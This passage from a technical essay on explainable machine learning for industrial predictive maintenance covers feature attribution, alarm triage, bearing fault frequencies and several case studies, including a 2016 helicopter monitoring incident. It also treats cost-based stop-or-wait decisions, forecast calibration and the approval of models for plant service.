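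Such plots are easy to over-interpret. Kapetanas, Weissenfeld and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for Industrial Predictive Maintenance in the UNDERPIN Manufacturing Dataspace*, applied both techniques to a model that predicts the temperature of a wind turbine's generator bearing. The predicted temperature rose sharply once the cooling water passed 30 °C. They also plotted a separate curve for each record. All the records came from one turbine, so the spread between the curves can only reflect different moments in its operation, but they took it as evidence that turbines differ and need individual limits. They warn against reading SHAP values as real-world causes, and the same warning applies to the 30 °C threshold.

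The next step is to look at the errors. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to tell from electric current whether a small computer was running normally, had a faulty fan or had too low a supply voltage. They split the current signal into five recognisable components, such as the local level and peaks, so an exact Shapley calculation needed only 32 combinations. The network relied most on the local level, and its errors coincided with drops in that component's relative contribution. Many errors occurred in a range of levels shared by normal running and the faulty fan.

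Jutte and Odyurt suspected the network was given too short a stretch of signal to tell the two apart. They lengthened each stretch from 100 to 400 points, and accuracy rose from 83.8 to 92.3 per cent. The explanation led to a specific correction, which is more than most case studies show. But they retested on the same recordings whose errors had prompted the change, and did not compare the approach with simply trying several lengths.

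A domain expert can tell whether a pattern makes physical sense, and repair records can help check that judgement. In a gas-compressor study that Cummins and colleagues describe, the researchers checked the readings that SHAP ranked highest against the reports filed with each fault. Where no fault labels exist, attributions can give the expert a starting point. In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) automatically grouped abnormal vibration and sound recordings, then used attributions to show experts which parts of the signal set each group apart.

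A model that disagrees with an expert may still be right. The Siemens attributions suggest that the networks used other characteristics to find faults that lacked the classic peaks. When the model and the expert disagree, the developer should ask for a test that would distinguish a real symptom from a shortcut, such as one using recordings of the same fault on another machine.

Developers can correct a model through its data, its inputs or its training. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, corrected the inputs of a model that inspects photographs of products for defects. Attributions showed that the model responded partly to fine-grained noise in the background. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, as a routine software update might. The noise disappeared, the anomaly scores fell, and the share of defects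 the model missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the photographs slightly before they reached the model removed most of the problem. After the switch, the model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 with the blur and 0.80 without it.

Developers can also build physical knowledge into training. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a literature review, describes a network that has to predict both a bearing's fault and its known fault frequencies. This steers the network towards the relevant part of the signal.

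The developer needs to retest the model on machines that were not used to find or correct the flaw. Ordinary test data are not enough, because they often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). The developer should also repeat the attributions, since a better score could come from a new shortcut.

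After release, accuracy becomes hard to measure because confirmed faults are rare and arrive late, but attributions are available straight away. If the model and the comparison values stay fixed, a lasting change in typical attributions, called attribution drift, means the inputs have changed in a way that affects the score. For the pump, the developers could record the shares during the first month and compare each later month's shares with those. If temperature began to add 0.10 to the score in ordinary running, the cause could be a new sensor, hot weather or real wear, and someone would have to find out which.

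Developers also have to check quiet periods, because a change can lower the scores, as it did with the photographs, and so produce fewer alerts to examine. If a changed sensor explains the drift, the developers can correct its readings. If the plant now runs differently, they should retrain the model. If nobody can find the cause, the safest course is to withdraw the model and rely on fixed limits until somebody does.

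### Interpretable models from the start

Much of this work is reconstructing what an opaque model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models instead when the stakes are high. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones, partly because developers who can read a model find mistakes in their data sooner.

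One candidate is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of model that matched every label for the dairy valve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits it with accuracy comparable to leading opaque models. An EBM learns a separate curve for each reading and adds up the results:

$$g(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that developers can plot and inspect. The curves can take almost any shape, so an EBM could represent the diffuser fault at Salem, which a linear regression could not. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of readings, and the invented pump would need one for vibration and temperature.

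The main reply is that some raw signals do not provide meaningful inputs. Measurement number 8,412 in a vibration recording has no meaning by itself, so neither would a curve for it. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) observes that an EBM's explanations are only as meaningful as the features it receives. Somebody first has to convert the signal into features, and may discard the sign of a fault in the process.

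Vieira and colleagues tested that reply fairly by comparing a convolutional network with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on four public bearing datasets. The forest received features that engineers understand, such as overall vibration and the strength of the known fault frequencies. The table gives AUROC on unseen bearings, using the network's best form of input in each case.

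| Dataset | Network | Random forest on engineered features |
|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Paderborn University | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Hanoi University of Science and Technology | 76.9% | 80.5% |

Each model did better on two datasets, and the results varied widely with the choice of training bearings. The comparison shows that engineered features can compete with automatic ones, but not that a readable model can, because nobody can read a whole random forest. The Paderborn result also suggests that engineering knowledge helps opaque models, since the network scored 55.1 per cent on the raw signal and 79.6 per cent on the envelope spectrum.

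One model in the Siemens study is a single rule that anyone can read. It reports a fault when enough of the envelope spectrum's energy lies at the expected frequency and its multiples. On real faults at the training speed, the convolutional network found 95.6 per cent and the rule 75.1 per cent, and the network raised far fewer false alarms. At 900 revolutions a minute, a speed absent from the training data, the rule found 84.4 per cent and the network 58.1 per cent. The rule takes shaft speed into account by design, whereas the network had to learn the effect of speed from recordings made at one speed.

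At the new speed, the rule found more faults than the network but raised many more false alarms. The published percentages imply that, of about 1,380 fault recordings, the rule missed roughly 215 and the network roughly 580. The rule raised about 600 false alarms, and the network about five. The researchers had tuned the rule's threshold on each test dataset, which favoured it. A lower alarm threshold might have let the network find more faults.

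These results don't favor either side in general, but they support building the readable model first and adopting the opaque one only if it performs better on unseen machines and at every speed the plant uses. The developers should count the errors that harm the plant most. If the hypothetical pump had no standby, 600 false alarms could rule out the simple rule, but if it had one, the network's extra missed faults would probably be the worse problem.

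## Operators and maintenance engineers: stop, inspect, repair or wait

Once developers release a fault model, its alerts go to people who did not build it. The control-room operator has minutes to respond, and the maintenance engineer has hours or weeks. Whether the hypothetical pump has a worn bearing or a misaligned shaft, the operator switches to the standby pump, so the operator does not need to know which fault it is. The engineer does, because a worn bearing needs replacing, while a misaligned shaft means realigning the motor and pump.

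### What an operator needs from an alarm

Process plants had rules for managing alarms long before they used machine learning. The main sources are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 (which developed from ISA-18.2), and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The standards define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that requires no response should not be an alarm.

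Before adding an alarm, engineers review it in a step called rationalisation. They record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available, and they set its priority from the consequence and the time. This works well for a fixed limit, which means much the same thing whenever a reading crosses it. A learned score can reach its alert level for many different reasons, as this comparison for the invented pump shows:

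| Entry in the alarm record | Bearing temperature above 85 °C | Fault score of 0.50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Worn bearing or lost lubrication | Any fault, or a harmless change in running conditions |
| Consequence | The bearing seizes | Depends on the fault |
| Response | Start the standby, then stop this pump | Depends on the fault |
| Time available | About 10 minutes | Unknown |

Feature attribution helps with the first entry but not with the other three. The time available depends mainly on how fast the readings are changing. A pump vibrating at 5.0 mm/s that trips at 9.0 mm/s has 40 days left if vibration is rising by 0.1 mm/s a day, but 40 minutes if it is rising by 0.1 mm/s a minute. The score could be 0.70 in both cases. The trend gives only a rough estimate, because damage often accelerates.

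One way to fit a learned score into alarm management is to write a separate record for each recognisable pattern of readings. For high vibration with a hot bearing, the response could be: "Keep the pump running and call maintenance. If vibration passes 7.0 mm/s or rises for ten minutes, switch to the standby." High motor current with normal vibration would have a different response. The operator should be able to open the record from the display that explains the alert.

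An alert that matches no known pattern could go to the maintenance engineer as a message, without sounding in the control room. That is acceptable for this pump because a separate trip protects it. It would be unsafe where the plant relies on the monitor for protection, because an unfamiliar pattern may be the only sign of a fault that nobody foresaw.

### Why alarms need triage

Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, because faults are rare. Suppose a plant monitors 200 machines for 50 weeks, or 10,000 machine-weeks, and 1 per cent of those machine-weeks include a fault. The model raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those with a fault and 5 per cent of those without one.

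| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.154$$

or about 15 per cent. Better detection would hardly help, since a model that caught all 100 faults would still raise 495 false alarms, and the share would only rise to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

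If the pump's score were well calibrated, at least half of all alerts at 0.50 or above would be real. At a plant where only 15 per cent are real, the score is badly calibrated, and an operator who takes 0.70 to mean a 70 per cent chance of a fault will be wrong most of the time. It would be more useful to the operator if the display showed the plant's own record, such as "15 of the last 100 alerts on these pumps were faults".

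This model would add about 12 alarms a week across the whole plant, and ten of them would send someone to a healthy machine. That is few alarms by the standard of EEMUA 191, which treats an average of less than one every ten minutes, or about 1,000 a week, as manageable in steady running. But staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking. Faubel and colleagues observe, without giving figures, that people in industry bypass models whose accuracy, and especially explainability, disappoints them.

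Triage means using quick checks to decide which alarms deserve attention first. An operator or engineer can check whether the sensor works, whether a second instrument agrees, and whether the load or product has just changed. Suppose these checks pass 90 per cent of the real alarms and reject 80 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and 99 false ones, so 45 per cent are real. But the checks also reject nine real faults, which raises the number missed from 10 to 19. Using triage to rank alarms, and rechecking the rejected ones a few days later, is safer than deleting them.

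The checks need information that the model did not have. If a vibration sensor comes loose and its reading jumps, attribution will correctly show that vibration raised the score, just as it would for a worn bearing. The explanation can therefore look equally convincing for a false alarm and a real one. It helps in triage by showing which reading to check with another instrument.

### From a high reading to a damaged part

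A ranking of inputs shows a maintenance engineer which sensors influenced the model's output, but not which part may be faulty. An explanation that links the output to a physical fault identifies the part and indicates what else the engineer should find.

Rolling bearings provide a good example. The frequency at which the balls strike a crack in the outer ring, which the Siemens researchers looked for in their networks' attributions, is

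$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here n is the number of balls, f is the number of shaft revolutions per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. The contact angle α is the angle by which the line of force through a ball tilts from a right angle to the shaft. The formula applies to a bearing whose outer ring stays still and whose balls roll without slipping.

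Suppose the pump's bearing has 9 balls, the shaft turns 30 times a second, d/D is 0.2 and the contact angle is zero. Then

$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{9}{2}\times30\times(1-0.2\times1)=108\text{ Hz}$$

The cage, the ring that keeps the balls apart, turns more slowly than the shaft, in this case 12 times a second. All nine balls pass the crack on each turn, which makes 108 impacts a second.

Other faults produce vibration at different frequencies. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, which gives 162 Hz. A misaligned shaft often vibrates strongly at twice the shaft speed, here 60 Hz, and a loose mounting tends to produce a series of peaks at 30, 60, 90 Hz and so on. An engineer can use the spectrum, which shows the strength of the vibration at each frequency, to distinguish faults that give the same overall reading of 5.0 mm/s.

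A useful explanation for the engineer would be: "Vibration raised the score most. It has a peak at 108 Hz, where a defect in the bearing's outer ring would appear." The engineer can test this before opening the pump. If the shaft slows to 25 revolutions a second, a peak caused by the outer ring should move to 90 Hz, while one caused by fixed-frequency electrical interference would stay at 108 Hz.

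Balls slip a little in practice, so the peak may be a per cent or two away from the calculated value. A bearing without the peak may still be damaged, since some of the damaged bearings in the Siemens tests lacked the classic pattern. Engineers also can't tell from the frequency how long the bearing will last.

Explanations can also be linked to physical quantities other than frequency, such as pressure and flow. Amin explained a model of thrust-bearing wear by plotting the SHAP results on the pump's performance curve, which relates pressure to flow. Pumps wear faster when they run far from their most efficient flow, so such a plot could lead an operator to change the flow and an engineer to inspect the bearing. Amin checked the explanations against the engineering laws of pumps, which tests whether they make physical sense but not whether staff would act on them correctly.

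### Four explanations of one alert

The four common forms of explanation support different next steps. For the alert on the invented pump, they would be:

| Form | Operator's next step | Maintenance engineer's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Check the vibration with a second instrument | Take a vibration spectrum before testing the motor |
| Counterfactual explanation | See how far vibration is above the level that would clear the alert | After the repair, check that vibration is well below 3.0 mm/s |
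| Rule | Confirm both readings, then follow the response written for that pattern | Look for faults that cause both vibration and heat |
| Similar past case | See how long the sister pump ran after its alert | Open the old work order, inspect the same bearing and reserve a spare |

The counterfactual supports the fewest actions. An operator who took it as advice could reduce the flow until the alert cleared, but the bearing would still be worn and the display would no longer show a warning. Pashami and colleagues likewise argue that a change that lengthens the forecast of a part's remaining useful life, but not its actual life, is useless at best and probably harmful.

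A rule suits the operator because it can have a written response attached. It is less useful to the engineer unless its conditions make physical sense, which they may not do even when the rule names a fault. Pashami and colleagues list rules for wind turbines in which an oil leak and damage to the generator bearing share one condition, a very spiky water temperature in an electrical protection circuit. The rules for the two faults differ only in a second statistic, which describes the peaks in the generator's power output. A value from 15 to 25 means an oil leak, and one from 25 to 500 means bearing damage. The paper gives no physical reason for this difference, so a technician cannot judge whether a value of 26 justifies inspecting the bearing.

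An explanation that cites a similar past case supports the most actions, because it comes with a record of what technicians found and did. But two pumps can have similar readings and different faults, so an engineer who remembers a worn bearing from an earlier case may stop looking for the fault too soon.

These forms of explanation work better together. The engineer's display could show that a peak at 108 Hz raised the score most, that the sister pump had the same peak last March, and that technicians replaced its bearing 19 days after the alert. The attribution helps the engineer find the relevant signal, vibration. The frequency suggests a fault in the outer ring, and the past case helps the engineer choose a spare part and a repair date. A single past case is weak evidence that this pump will also last 19 days, and the decision to wait that long depends partly on cost, which is for the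 manager to judge.

### Metro trains and rolling mills

A system on the Porto metro in Portugal uses rules to explain alarms about the units that supply trains with compressed air. Each unit feeds the suspension that keeps the train level. The unit has no backup, so the operating company must withdraw the train as soon as it fails. Since March 2020, the system has recorded data from eight sensors and eight digital signals on two trains every second and transmitted them every five minutes.

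*A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. As at Salem, an autoencoder raises an alarm when its error in reconstructing the readings is too large. At the same time, a second model learns rules that predict the size of that error from the readings. When an alarm occurs, the system shows the rules that apply, so staff can see which sensors contributed and work out which component is involved. A later study of data from the same metro, *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025), produces local rules for each failure and global rules for all the data.

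One of Pashami and colleagues' rules predicts an error of about 219 when a signal called "dig7" exceeds 2,258. They connect this rule with an oil leak in the compressor's motor. They connect another, which applies when "dig8" exceeds 251, with an air leak beyond the pneumatic control panel. The rules don't include these faults, so a technician would also need the researchers' commentary. The sensor names matter too. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) presents the second rule with the signal called "Flowrate", which a technician can connect with a leak.

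However, the two papers link high flow to different faults. Pashami and colleagues associate it with an air leak, while the 2025 framework lists it among the signs of an oil leak in the compressor. Both could be accurate about their own data, since the models differ and the recordings may too. But a technician who received both explanations would have two different places to start looking.

Pashami and colleagues also treat the predicted error as a measure of the fault's severity. This assumption needs evidence, because a harmless but unfamiliar condition could produce a large error, and a dangerous fault could produce a small one, as the diffuser fault did at Salem.

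Neither paper describes a technician using a rule to choose a repair. In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), who include several of the metro researchers, say that rules can help experts spot abnormal behaviour in a sensor or module but do not identify the root cause. They warn that an imprecise explanation can lead a maintenance team to the wrong decision and leave the faulty component unrepaired. They do not say how often this has happened.

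ArcelorMittal Poland has to decide when to replace the work rolls that press steel into thinner strip in its mills. Defects in a roll can mark the steel, so the company replaces each pair more than once a day, after a set distance or time. Reconditioning the rolls is expensive, and a good wear forecast could let them run longer. Pashami and colleagues built models that detect anomalies in hot rolling, separate high wear from low, and predict wear in cold rolling.

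They explained these models with SHAP and counterfactuals, and say the explanations showed which readings caused the abnormal state and helped find its root cause. They give no example of staff replacing a roll earlier or later as a result. "Caused" is too strong because, as they note, each rolling stand can affect the others, so the reading that raised the score most may come from a healthy stand reacting to a fault elsewhere. Whoever decides when to change a roll probably needs a wear forecast, its uncertainty and the risk of marking the steel more than a ranking of readings.

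### What nuclear maintenance staff did with a diagnosis

Idaho National Laboratory's work includes direct evidence from users. Walker and colleagues put the three diagnostic models for Salem's cooling-water pumps into a program called VIPER. Its main screen shows each model's diagnosis and confidence, the combined vote, a table of the readings that influenced each model, a forecast, and a chart comparing the current reading with past data.

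Seven people with some experience of nuclear maintenance or its software tried the program in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. They first explored it for ten minutes without instructions, while a researcher operated it for them remotely. The researcher then took them through a case of fouling and asked about the design. Six could state the current diagnosis when asked. Five found the diagnostic information clear, and the other two found it too complex.

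Most of them said they relied on the table of influential readings to verify the diagnosis. A table of what influenced a model cannot verify its diagnosis, although Walker and colleagues take this reliance as a sign that people were using the table as intended. In the fouling case where two models wrongly outvoted the third, differential temperature was the most influential reading for all three, so an engineer comparing the top entries could not have told the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones.

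The chart of past data is a better check because it compares the pump with its own history and does not depend on the model's reasoning. Several participants found it very helpful, and three wanted more context, such as examples of healthy and fouled pumps. Visitors to a staff event at the utility made similar requests when asked what was missing after a two-to-five-minute demonstration. Three wanted to see the normal minimum and maximum, and two wanted the time to failure. These are close to the consequence and the time available, which alarm records must include.

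The comparison with past data can also show when a case is borderline. In one screenshot, a model diagnosed a diffuser fault with 100 per cent confidence when the bearing was at 107.77 °F, just below the 107.91 °F upper limit of the range that indicated this fault. An engineer who saw only the confidence would have had no reason to take a second measurement.

The study reports what seven people said they used. It did not compare their decisions with and without the table, so it does not show whether the table would have led to better repairs. Four of the seven also expected the zoom control to enlarge the graphs, but it only changed the size of the text. A similar problem contributed to a helicopter accident.

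### A helicopter warning that engineers could not confirm

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A carrying nine passengers lost tail rotor control while landing on a gas platform in the North Sea. It hit the deck heavily and came to rest near the edge, having turned about 180 degrees. Nobody was hurt. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that a bearing in the tail rotor's control mechanism had failed and that the monitoring system had detected the problem the day before (*Air Accident Report*, 2018).

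The system used a fixed limit rather than a learned model. It measured high-frequency vibration in the tail gearbox and divided it by that helicopter's average, so a normal reading was about 1. The limit was 1.75, and the highest reading on the last flight of 27 December was just over 17.

That evening, an engineer transferred the data to a ground computer. The main program showed all green indicators and no alerts. The gearbox reading was in a separate tool, which charted readings but did not raise an alert when one passed the limit. The chart covered almost 12 weeks, so the last flight was squeezed into one end. The engineer and a colleague noticed something odd but could not zoom in.

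In this tool, the chart enlarged only if the user dragged the mouse down and to the right, and dragging in any other direction cancelled the zoom. In the main program, dragging up and to the right also worked. The engineer meant to tell his supervisor about the odd chart, but forgot. The helicopter returned to service the next morning.

A reading of 17 against a limit of 1.75 was reason enough for the engineers to keep the helicopter on the ground and investigate, even though the measurement could not show which of several bearings was damaged. One sentence with those two numbers would have been more useful than the chart. The manufacturer's newer software opens with a list of every reading above its limit and the alerts that need action under the maintenance manual. The helicopter's operator had been trying it out since 2015, but the manufacturer did not issue the necessary revision to the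 manual until March 2017.

A more sensitive limit would not have helped either, because a reading of 17 was far above both the limit of 2.5 and the earlier limit of 1.75. The manufacturer had raised the limit in the newer software in 2015 because there were too many false alerts, and it restored the lower one after the accident.

The pilots had a different decision to make and received no information from the monitor. On the first flight of 28 December, the system collected 12 sets of gearbox data, the last nine of which were above the limit, but nobody could see the data until the helicopter returned to base. When the helicopter turned unexpectedly by 45 degrees during take-off from another platform, the crew landed again, attributed the turn to wind, and took off a second time. A support team in Norway found the previous day's high readings and contacted the operator at 13:11, more than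 four hours after the accident.

The investigators recommended showing crews any reading above its limit, at least before take-off and after landing. According to *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a record of the responses updated in January 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency declined to require this, arguing that vibration monitoring is rarely reliable enough to justify telling a pilot in flight to land immediately. The investigators replied that they had deliberately left warnings during flight out of the recommendation. A crew on the deck can stay there, so a warning before take-off needs much less certainty than one that would make a crew in flight land immediately.

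## Managers: paying, postponing, approving and answering for the result

The maintenance engineer suspects a worn bearing and recommends replacing it. The manager has to decide whether to stop production for the repair now or wait for the planned outage in 30 days. Somebody also had to decide earlier whether to put the monitor into service, and somebody has to answer for its errors.

Feature attribution hardly helps a manager decide whether to stop the pump or wait. Vibration could add 0.40 to the pump's score whether the bearing had a 2 per cent or a 12 per cent chance of failing before the outage. The manager needs to know that chance, how uncertain it is, and what a failure would cost.

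### Stop now or wait for the outage

Suppose the standby pump is away for overhaul, so repairing this one means stopping production. Stopping now costs 40,000 euros. Waiting costs 15,000 euros if the pump lasts until the outage, and 500,000 euros if it fails first. If p is the probability of failure before the outage, the average cost of waiting is

$$15{,}000\,(1-p)+500{,}000\,p=15{,}000+485{,}000\,p$$

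Waiting is cheaper on average if this comes to less than 40,000 euros, which means

$$p<\frac{25{,}000}{485{,}000}\approx5.2\%$$

The same rule works for other approvals. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) calculates the highest acceptable failure probability by dividing the cost of a wrong rejection by the combined cost of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance. For the pump, a needless stop wastes 25,000 euros and a failure that a stop would have prevented wastes 460,000 euros, so the limit is again 5.2 per cent.

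The manager cannot use the fault score of 0.70 as p, because the score concerns whether the pump has a fault. A pump with a worn bearing may run for weeks, so the manager needs a forecast of failure within a stated period.

Suppose a prognosis model puts that probability between 2 and 12 per cent:

| Probability of failure | Cost of stopping now | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
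| 2% | €40,000 | €24,700 | Wait, by €15,300 |
| 7% | €40,000 | €48,950 | Stop, by €8,950 |
| 12% | €40,000 | €73,200 | Stop, by €33,200 |

The range includes the break-even point, so the manager cannot decide from the range alone. If all values are equally likely, the average is 7 per cent and the manager should stop. If the low values are much more likely, waiting may be cheaper, so the developers should report which part of the range is most likely as well as its ends.

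The manager can also pay for more information. Suppose estimates of 2 and 12 per cent are equally likely to be right, and a vibration test could show which one is. Without the test, the manager stops and pays 40,000 euros. With it, the manager waits if the answer is 2 per cent, at an average cost of 24,700 euros, and stops if it is 12 per cent, at a cost of 40,000 euros. The average across both outcomes is 32,350 euros, so the test is worth up to 7,650 euros. An explanation that shows a peak at the frequency of an outer-ring defect can help the manager indirectly, because the engineer then knows which test to run.

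The cost of failure is uncertain too. The break-even probability would rise to 10.6 per cent if a failure cost 250,000 euros, and fall to 2.5 per cent if it cost a million. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) gives planners a range of justified replacement times instead of a single date. The range narrows as failure becomes more expensive relative to planned replacement.

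Some managers will pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) compares schedules that minimize average cost with schedules that minimize average cost in the worst tenth of cases. In its constructed example, the second type of schedule had one machine serviced a period earlier and raised the overall average cost only from 148.81 to 149.16.

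### Why safety limits stay out of the sum

The 500,000 euros cover damage and lost production, not injuries. The pump's trip at 9.0 mm/s is a safety limit, and the manager must not raise or bypass it to save the cost of a stop, however low the forecast risk. The plant's other protections may depend on the trip working, and the people a failure would injure are not the ones who save money by waiting. A forecast can justify stopping the pump before it reaches the limit.

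HSE, the UK's Health and Safety Executive, takes a similar view in its principles for cost-benefit analysis. A plant cannot use such an analysis as its only argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or use it to undermine existing standards and good practice. Where HSE does accept the analysis, the plant must still adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but one rule of thumb it lists, as a starting point, is that a plant should accept costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. By that rule, a plant would have to fit a guard that cost 25,000 euros and prevented harm to workers valued at 10,000 euros.

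Some risks are too high for any such comparison. A draft of HSE's principles, hosted by the UK pipeline operators' association (UKOPA, 2004), rules out unacceptable risks "irrespective of cost" unless there are exceptional reasons. Under *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), US nuclear operators must shut down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit, record the cause and wait for the regulator's permission to restart it.

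### Checking the probabilities

The break-even rule works only if the forecasts are calibrated. To check this, developers group past forecasts of similar size and compare the average forecast in each group with the share of pumps that failed. Suppose the plant has 200 past forecasts, each for 30 days:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Failures | Share that failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
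| Below 5% | 100 | 2% | 3 | 3% | 1 point |
| 5 to 20% | 60 | 10% | 12 | 20% | 10 points |
| Above 20% | 40 | 40% | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

A graph of the failure shares against the average forecasts is called a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number by weighting each gap by the group's share of the forecasts:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert o_m-f_m\rvert=0.5\times1+0.3\times10+0.2\times10=5.5\text{ points}$$

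Here n is the number of forecasts in group m, N is the total, o is the share that failed and f is the average forecast. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) applies the same measure to gearbox and motor faults, using ten groups and comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy.

In all three groups, pumps failed more often than forecast, so a manager who relied on these forecasts would wait too often. The ECE does not show whether forecasts are too low or too high. It can also be low for a useless model. Overall, 35 of the 200 forecasts ended in failure, so a model that gave 17.5 per cent every time would have an ECE of zero without helping anyone choose which pump to repair.

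The group below 5 per cent matters most for decisions to wait, but it is hard to check. Three failures in 100 forecasts are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 8.5 per cent, a range that includes the break-even point. It would take about 400 forecasts with the same failure rate to bring the upper end down to 5.2 per cent. Most plants don't have that many for one type of pump, so they may need to combine records with other sites or ask the supplier for them.

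Calibration can also get much worse while accuracy barely changes. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a model that detects faults in a simulated motor-driven valve for a space launcher. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 4 points on test data in which 75 per cent of samples were faulty, the same share as in its training data. On data with 14 per cent faulty samples, the ECE was 44 points, although accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. Real plants have even fewer faults, so a model trained on balanced data is likely to overestimate the risk of a fault.

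According to *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026), a simple correction called temperature scaling can reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) without changing accuracy. But a correction needs data that resemble the plant's. Two other standard corrections, fitted to the valve model's original data, only reduced the 44 points to about 40.

Managers who order parts also need to know how certain the diagnosis is. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies conformal prediction to railway track circuits. This method gives a set of possible faults designed to include the true one at a chosen rate, here 99 per cent. If the set contains two faults, a manager can reserve spares for both.

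### Putting a model into service

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, advises plant owners to check first whether an established technique would meet their needs. It includes a fictional business case for a model that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, which a manager can verify. But the only consequence the case lists under "Risk" for a wrong prediction is that staff might replace equipment too early. For the pump, a missed failure would cost far more, so the approval should set separate limits for false alarms and missed failures.

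A manager can get the evidence by running the model beside the existing procedure. The plant keeps its fixed limits and inspection rounds, and the model's alerts don't change the maintenance schedule. One engineer reads the alerts and intervenes only if one suggests danger. The software stores each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Technicians also inspect a random sample of machines that had no alerts, because otherwise the plant would find only the missed faults that ended in a breakdown. The manager sets the pass marks beforehand so nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

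A trial like this takes longer to measure missed failures than false alarms. If ten pumps fail during the year and the model warned of all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The plant can add records from other sites or tests with deliberately damaged parts, and require a margin above the pass mark when failures are few. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) applies such a margin when approving manufacturing processes, and estimates that the margin reduces losses most when a wrong approval costs much more than a wrong rejection.

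The approval should then limit the model to the conditions of the trial. For the pump, it could cover only bearing faults at shaft speeds from 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions a minute. It should forbid staff to skip inspection rounds just because the model has raised no alarms, and it should expire after a year or when someone replaces a sensor. CISA also recommends a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and contracts that let the plant switch off AI features in suppliers' products.

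CISA calls for clear accountability for AI decisions and wants senior leaders and suppliers involved. In practice, the plant should name one person who approves the model, one who maintains it and one who decides on each repair. A supplier can be responsible for reporting flaws in the model, but it does not know what else is happening at the plant, so the plant's manager should decide whether to keep a pump running.

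That manager needs a record that lets someone else reconstruct the decision. EU law adds logging duties for some systems, but a log of the model's outputs would not include the costs or the alternatives. For the pump, the record could read:

> 4 May, 10:20. Model version 4.1 forecast a 2 to 12 per cent chance of failure before the outage on 3 June, and its inputs are saved. The break-even probability is 5.2 per cent, assuming a failure costs €500,000. A vibration test found early damage to the outer ring, and the engineer's revised estimate is 3 per cent. On the advice of maintenance engineer M. Costa, production manager J. Weber decided to wait, repeat the test weekly, and stop the pump if vibration passes 7.0 mm/s.

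If the pump fails anyway, this record helps distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. At a true risk of 3 per cent, about one in 33 decisions to wait will end in failure. The records also provide the forecasts and outcomes for the next calibration check.

### Explanations that led to better semiconductors

Managers also decide which improvements to pay for. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) provides evidence on this decision from a field experiment at the chip maker Hitachi ABB in Switzerland. The company wanted to raise its yield, the share of transistor chips that pass the final test, and could afford to try two changes.

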